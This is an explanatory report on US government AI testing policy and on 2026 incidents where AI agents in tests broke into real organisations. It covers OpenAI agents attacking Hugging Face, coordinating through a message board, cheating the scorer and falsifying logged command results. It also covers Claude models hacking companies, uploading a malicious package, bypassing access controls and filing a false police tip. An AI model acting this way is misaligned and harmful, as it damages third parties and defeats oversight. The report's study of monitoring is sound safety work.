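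The order bars the agencies from using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval process. The Congressional Research Service sees several possible gaps in a voluntary scheme. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

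The framework would also not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The order does not ask agencies to test what models do without instructions. The period of access depends on a planned release, but AI agents have broken into outside systems during training and testing, sometimes months before any release.

### The framework that stayed secret

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the White House's AI framework as a set of voluntary assessments of whether advanced American models can carry out cyber-attacks. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying on 3 August that the framework had been "complete by the deadline". Officials discussed it with companies the next day, and people familiar with the talks said the White House didn't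 plan to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

Only companies that might take part were given the details of the framework, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Axios expected the framework to contain rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. The question of foreign governments became more pressing for Britain in September, when the White House reportedly asked developers to give new models to American agencies first.

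Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued for the text under freedom of information law. The government handed over 132 pages in September but blacked out nearly everything of substance. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the pages revealed little more than the names of two officials involved. The latest source, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), still found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners.

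### The centre after the order

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, though testing continued inside the government. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The White House had also made the centre take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

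In November, Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is broadly right about test results, though the Kimi K3 assessment is an important exception. It is too broad if "research" includes methods, since the centre has published its draft on uplift and, with the NSA and CISA, October guidance on incidents during AI training and tests, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes. The gap in reports on American models had already lasted about a year and a half before the halt in June, but the halt made it harder to close, just as models became capable of serious attacks. The framework met its August deadline, so waiting for it can no longer explain the lack of reports.

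Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wants to sell powerful models has reasons to prefer a technical agency it already knows, but it is also worse off if nobody credible can confirm its safety claims.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration dropped Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of choosing him. The *Journal* reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials connected this with its feud with Anthropic. Mitchell describes it as a change of plan about who would direct the centre, and withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

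The centre's budget is $10 million a year. AP puts this at about one eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. The smaller budget helps explain why the centre relies on partners such as Scale for new tests. Scale believes these tests are needed, but it has an interest in that view because it would like to build many more of them.

AP also reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

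### Secrecy and independence

Testers have good reasons to keep tests of hacking ability secret. A detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. Developers could also train models on published questions, which is a reason Max Fenkell of Scale gives for withholding DualChem's data. And a company that knew the exact threshold for a covered model might adjust its model to score just below it.

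But these reasons apply to the test material and perhaps to the threshold. They don't justify withholding how long reviews last, what confidentiality terms companies accept or what qualifies a trusted partner. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that testers can publish informative scores without revealing how to carry out an attack. AP compares the testing to car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Governments have more to keep secret when they test hacking capabilities, but buyers and other companies have the same need to know which products failed.

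Supporters told AP that closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The centre could also get faster access to classified information about threats, and developers may find it harder to ignore a request the president backs. So far these benefits are mostly hopes, since the centre has neither a larger budget nor a permanent director.

Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry or the president, though AP reports no case of this happening. But the removal of the May announcement and the treatment of Burns show that the White House is willing to intervene in the centre's work and staffing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice adds that treating model safety as a national security matter leaves less room for privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, a concern that would apply even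 if every test result were accurate.

Informal reporting is a particular weakness because, without a formal chain of command, Congress may not know whom to question about a delayed or changed report. Secrecy makes the problem worse because the public has no earlier version to compare with what the government releases. The *Journal*'s report also describes a rivalry over who should evaluate models, with some officials complaining that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. If they are right, the centre could lose influence even with the White House's attention.

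The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the tests classified, but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the agencies concerned, and don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

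Publishing the criteria would cost little and be hard to object to on security grounds. The assessors would probably catch technical errors and reduce the influence of developers. They would be less effective against political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose them and the same agencies already fund their work. Letting them report disagreements to Congress, in closed session if necessary, would protect them better.

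### The White House accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding".

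An outside auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules, for example by comparing its monitoring promises with its logs. As with embedded evaluators, the auditor's value would depend on its independence from the company. AP noted in November that companies can limit the access of the independent evaluators they hire and do without their evaluations. The administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord.

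Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role remains for government testers if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. One answer is that a government can put every company's models through the same tests, including classified tests, and compare the results. A company also can't replace a government agency with a more agreeable tester, although under the executive order it can decline to submit a model.

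## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

During a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a known flaw in a piece of software into a working attack and retrieve a hidden flag, as in AISI's capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face together from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026.

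About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers, as AISI does in its own tests. The dates below come mostly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on an internal server and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
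| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI found the intrusion and began rebuilding the server |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
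| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the test |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its part in it |
| 26 August | – | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

### Why the victim disclosed first

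Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several signals together pointed to an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's own AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards stopped them from processing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

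Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and published its account three days after cutting off access, saying it did not know which model had powered the attackers. The agents had worked through other people's accounts and computers, which made the attack harder to trace. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the case as one of the first in which an AI agent had driven a cyber-attack.

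OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had exposed its data. The alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems came two days later. While following it up, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies made the connection the same day they compared this evidence.

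OpenAI says the activity behind the 19 July alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the link, or heard about it from Hugging Face. OpenAI's first public statement, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered, described the second model as "pre-release". The August report calls it a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

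### What OpenAI's monitoring recorded

OpenAI was monitoring its research systems. A security tool looked for suspicious network activity, and other software raised an alert when a service failed. OpenAI also kept transcripts of the runs, including the agents' written reasoning. But it had used automated monitors of such reasoning mostly on the programming agents its staff worked with, and much less on research runs like these.

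In the transcripts, one agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems, and others openly discussed how to cheat. A monitor reading them during the test would have had a good chance of detecting a problem.

The earlier signs, however, were visible without the transcripts. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why.

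On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, told its supplier about the flaw and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. The staff who dealt with the alerts seem to have fixed a faulty server without asking what its misuse revealed about the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' version fits the events of 27 June better, because the responders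 had already identified the behaviour and linked it to the test causing it.

### How the outside investigation worked

OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days there over three visits between the evening of 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they received and what they could not examine.

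OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. On the first two visits, the investigators relied on a selection of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set only for the third visit, after METR pointed out the gap. To check the new set, METR traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

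Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes, some of which METR did not notice for some time. One agent summarised an incident in which an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attackers, and METR cannot rule out that it misled the investigators. METR found no specific case of this, but is less confident in its findings than it would be for an incident that people could check by hand.

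The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They could ask for more data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had investigated the incident.

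These are serious omissions for anyone interested in monitoring. The outside report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but the only public account of how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts is OpenAI's own. In late July, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask how the agents' motives had arisen from their training. The agreement with OpenAI did not go that far.

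OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment and says that, apart from the cuts it points out, the report omits nothing important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but admits that in some judgement calls it considered how to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This is a real conflict, because investigators who need an invitation have a reason to be tactful.

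### About 1,200 agents and 700 attackers

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started what became the main message board and asked there for help with a task it had decided was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

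Well under a tenth of the agents in the test therefore used the board. But METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. A few risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A test that runs one agent at a time would give little warning of this group behaviour.

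Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

METR's search found only between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was going on, and none did, so a developer can't count on agents to report one another. The agents sometimes showed restraint, but they treated the board as the authority to consult. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

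### What the agents wanted

METR thinks that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the findings, says that this took them less than four hours. But after reading the ExploitGym research paper, the agents concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

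To assess the motive, METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
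| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose a main motive, they picked the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or other agents' records in about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. It therefore says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer. Many of the attacking agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

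OpenAI emphasises the other motive, stealing solutions, and Fortune (2026) likewise described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The two explanations overlap, since most of the 100 agents showed an interest in both, but the difference matters for prevention. If the agents mainly wanted answers, keeping answers off the internet would remove much of their reason to attack. If METR is right, they would still have had a reason, and removing impossible tasks from the test would probably help more. METR's reading is more convincing because it rests on a systematic look at the agents' reasoning, but the 60% figure is too uncertain to settle the matter.

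### Did the agents alter the records?

The two reports differ more sharply on whether the agents tampered with the logs. OpenAI says that the agents tried to, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead.

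Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded whatever the agents' tools returned, even when the agents had falsified it. OpenAI doesn't say this explicitly, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique, and no agent that had changed earlier log entries. It warns that it could have missed subtler cases.

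Planning around METR's finding is safer, because a monitor that checks only commands and their results could be looking at false information. The agents' reasoning was more reliable evidence. They described their tampering openly there, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not read it. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool automatic checks and showed few signs of wanting to deceive people.

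### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change was to widen its monitoring of training runs and tests, as described in the first section. It aims to monitor every task in which a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff on duty cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

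On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Under the new deadlines, the pause would have come by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents began reading the passwords and keys.

OpenAI claims that its new system would also have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but METR's terms did not allow it to check such claims. OpenAI doesn't say how often the system raises false alarms, which matters for hacking tests because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker. The system will also work less well on models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less.

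On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the test go on, so better detection would not have been enough. In August, OpenAI was therefore still developing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who has to take part in the response and who can stop a run. Staff would have to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents, for example. These rules address the June mistake more directly than the new monitors do.

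OpenAI is adding more sensors and decoys to its research network, restricting the network's outside connections and building a tool that can halt a given test everywhere at once. It needed such a tool in July, when staff reported by the 23rd that every task using the research model's family had been shut down, but the company found another version still in use on the 29th. Later searches of old logs, covered in the next section, found other unauthorised actions that nobody had noticed at the time.

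### The official inquiries

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew where it came from. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios, and California's attorney general has also opened one. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reports that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the breach can't be the only reason for it.

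These inquiries could examine why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June and who else at OpenAI knew about the message board, because they do not depend on an invitation from the company or on the terms it agreed with METR.

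## Searching the logs: unauthorised actions found months later

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to search their stored transcripts for other unauthorised actions. Both companies found some, many of them months old. The affected organisations often hadn't noticed them either.

### Live monitors and later searches

A developer can run automated monitors while an agent works, or search the transcripts afterwards. A live monitor can prevent harm. In August 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A later search comes too late to stop the action, but it covers the whole run, and the developer can repeat it after learning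 of a new kind of misbehaviour.

Both methods can draw on an agent's actions, network traffic and written reasoning. Each action may look ordinary on its own. Programmers routinely open email accounts, register with websites and upload software packages, but in one of Anthropic's tests these steps together amounted to an attack. A monitor has to read the actions in sequence to recognise such an attack, as OpenAI's investigative agents do.

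Network traffic shows where data went, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. AISI discovered its July incident from network traffic. But a false report submitted through a public web form produces much the same traffic as an honest one.

An agent's written reasoning is often the best evidence of why it did something, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face openly discussed their cheating in their reasoning. But this reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old incidents, those that read the reasoning after the event missed the worst case, because it led them to classify the model as being in a simulation. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning less reliable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

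A monitor also needs information about what the operator allowed. In a hacking test, only the list of permitted targets distinguishes an acceptable run from a break-in. If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor raises an alarm, it may learn to evade detection instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic modified its classifier for reinforcement learning to reduce that incentive.

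The simplest reason developers miss an unauthorised action is that they didn't check the transcript. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling works for common behaviour, but if a breach happens in a single run, checking one run in ten leaves a 90% chance of missing it.

### Three breaches in misconfigured tests

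Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 runs of cyber tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag test run with Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

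Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website had the same name as its fictional target. In four runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account, and getting an email address required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a number, but eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

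An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic at first found this somewhat encouraging, but when the company later re-ran the model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach before publishing its account had not detected the intrusions.

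In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had mostly reasoned as if the internet were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and re-run the model from that point. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

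Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The revised account is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as reading the logs. As the revision shows, a quick log search can establish within days that a breach occurred but may misidentify the cause.

### The fourth breach and a wider search

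The July search had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but it missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, before METR had investigated anything. They showed a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

SecurityWeek reports that 87% of this model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% suggested they might belong to an unrelated third party. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than the others, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task after finding it couldn't reach its target.

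Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known breaches again and no others as serious.

### Forms, fees and a false murder tip

The next stage covered less serious cases, including tests in which Anthropic had deliberately given Claude internet access. A web address in the transcript is no warning sign in such a test, so the reviewer has to judge whether each use of a website was one that Anthropic intended. The company published the results on 9 October, in four categories. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives these examples:

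| Category | What a model did |
|---|---|
| Exploiting basic software flaws | Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in its code and ran its calculations on the university's server |
| Submitting forms | An unreleased model could not use a practice copy of a government form, so it submitted the real one |
| Getting round access controls or fees | Claude Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying |
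| Using link shorteners | Several models got round Anthropic's limit on the length of web addresses, which helps to block injection attacks |

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as at Hugging Face. At least one happened outside testing, when Mythos 5 queried the state agency's database while doing ordinary work for an Anthropic researcher.

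Hoefer says the unreleased model's form was an American visa application. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the State Department received 20 of these applications, all incomplete, and processed none. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece that cites a department official, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026.

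The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

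Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. That may well be right, but an investigator who received the tip would still have been misled. The case also shows why a list of forbidden actions is a poor guide for a monitor, since nothing on the list covered inventing a witness.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In testing, its new measures blocked every reported case, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, so the result is limited evidence that the measures would block unfamiliar ones. The measures cover most, but not all, of its evaluations and internal use of frontier models. The Haiku 4.5 case shows that monitoring designed for the most powerful models can miss a weaker one with a web browser.

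### OpenAI's review

OpenAI's search also grew out of its Hugging Face investigation. On 25 September it said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, about possible effects on their websites. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) reported that the company expected the review to take months more. Altman said OpenAI was working through the cases in order of severity and had not moved as fast as it would have liked.

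The most serious government case in this review was in Australia. On 18 June an agent got past access restrictions on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September and says it found no sign of access to patient records.

In the United States, agents took public information from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to the agency's systems, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. But the agents republished SEC data on another website, which OpenAI had not intended. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, drawing on the BBC, reports that OpenAI calls some of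 this unprompted posting "agent spam".

The same review found at least 53 cases where an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepts that this didn't justify what the agents did. The cases predate extra protections for training data, and OpenAI is trying to get the images removed.

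### What outsiders found

Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found further cases without access to OpenAI's logs. It came across data on the open web with new details of what OpenAI's agents had done on government sites, and passed the data to OpenAI. It also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude attack on the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases.

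Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at government sites in five states, including California and New York. It couldn't clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. Public traces can reveal cases that a company has missed or not disclosed, but the company's logs may be the only way to establish which model was responsible.

Sunny writes in *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

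According to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during an outside firm's capture-the-flag test, and the *Wall Street Journal* made this public on 18 September. The article is polemical, but its dates for the Australian and Philadelphia cases agree with other reports. Metz and colleagues also name Meta among the developers whose models have carried out hacks.

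Defences at some affected organisations worked without anyone knowing an AI agent was involved. For example, PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, and Philadelphia's spam filter stopped the tip. But the operator of one link-shortening service noticed the unusual use and wrote to Anthropic, Freedom Bunker reports.

### How long it took

The table gives the dates for the main cases, starting with the oldest.

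| Case | Action | Developer found it | Affected party told | Time from action to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Over 13 months for the first 19 |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August or early September | By 9 September | At least 6 months |
| First three breaches (Anthropic) | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 27 July | Up to about 4 months |
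| Three companies (Google) | May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | Not stated | 10 September | 84 days |
| Philadelphia murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so almost 90% of the delay came before the company knew about the tip. A reporting deadline that runs from when a company discovers an incident would have affected only the last nine days. The 84 days in the Australian case can't be divided this way without knowing when OpenAI found the access.

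### The missing denominator

These delays are not a reliable guide to how many incidents remain undiscovered, because the table covers only incidents that someone has found. It leaves out any action from this summer that a search will first uncover next year, so typical delays may be longer than those shown. The delays also depend on when a company chose to look. Anthropic searched transcripts of hacking tests first and other kinds later, which probably explains much of the delay in finding the visa applications.

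Calculating the rate of unauthorised actions requires the number of runs in which an agent had the opportunity to take one, and the result depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first three breaches involved six of the 141,006 runs in its original search, or about one in 23,500. All four breaches involved seven runs among the 481 million transcripts in the wider search, or about one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little chance to break into anything. Counting only the 9.2 million that did show such signs gives a rate of about one in 1.3 million.

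Agents took unauthorised actions in 8% of AISI's July runs, in which they had live internet access and a hacking task. That figure isn't directly comparable, because AISI counted lesser actions as well as break-ins. But it suggests how much the rate can rise when it is calculated only from runs where agents have both a reason and an opportunity to take such actions.

The rate of unauthorised actions also depends on the unit counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports results from the company's later searches as shares of completions, which are single responses by the model. It puts attempts to get round restrictions at less than 0.01% of completions, but a long run can contain a thousand completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, about 10% of such runs would include at least one attempt (1 −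 0.9999^1000).

Estimating what remains undetected takes two more figures, the share of relevant runs that a company has searched and the share of incidents that its search catches:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ (share searched × share caught)

If a company searches half of its runs with a method that catches half of the incidents in them, and finds ten, it should expect about 40 in total. This estimate assumes that the searched runs resemble the rest, which won't be true if the company searched the riskiest runs first.

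Developers rarely know what share of unauthorised actions their log searches catch. Anthropic's wider search found all four known breaches again, which is encouraging, but a method that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. These were also severe cases that the company already knew about. Developers could test a search better by hiding many invented incidents in the logs, some of them subtle, and counting how many it finds.

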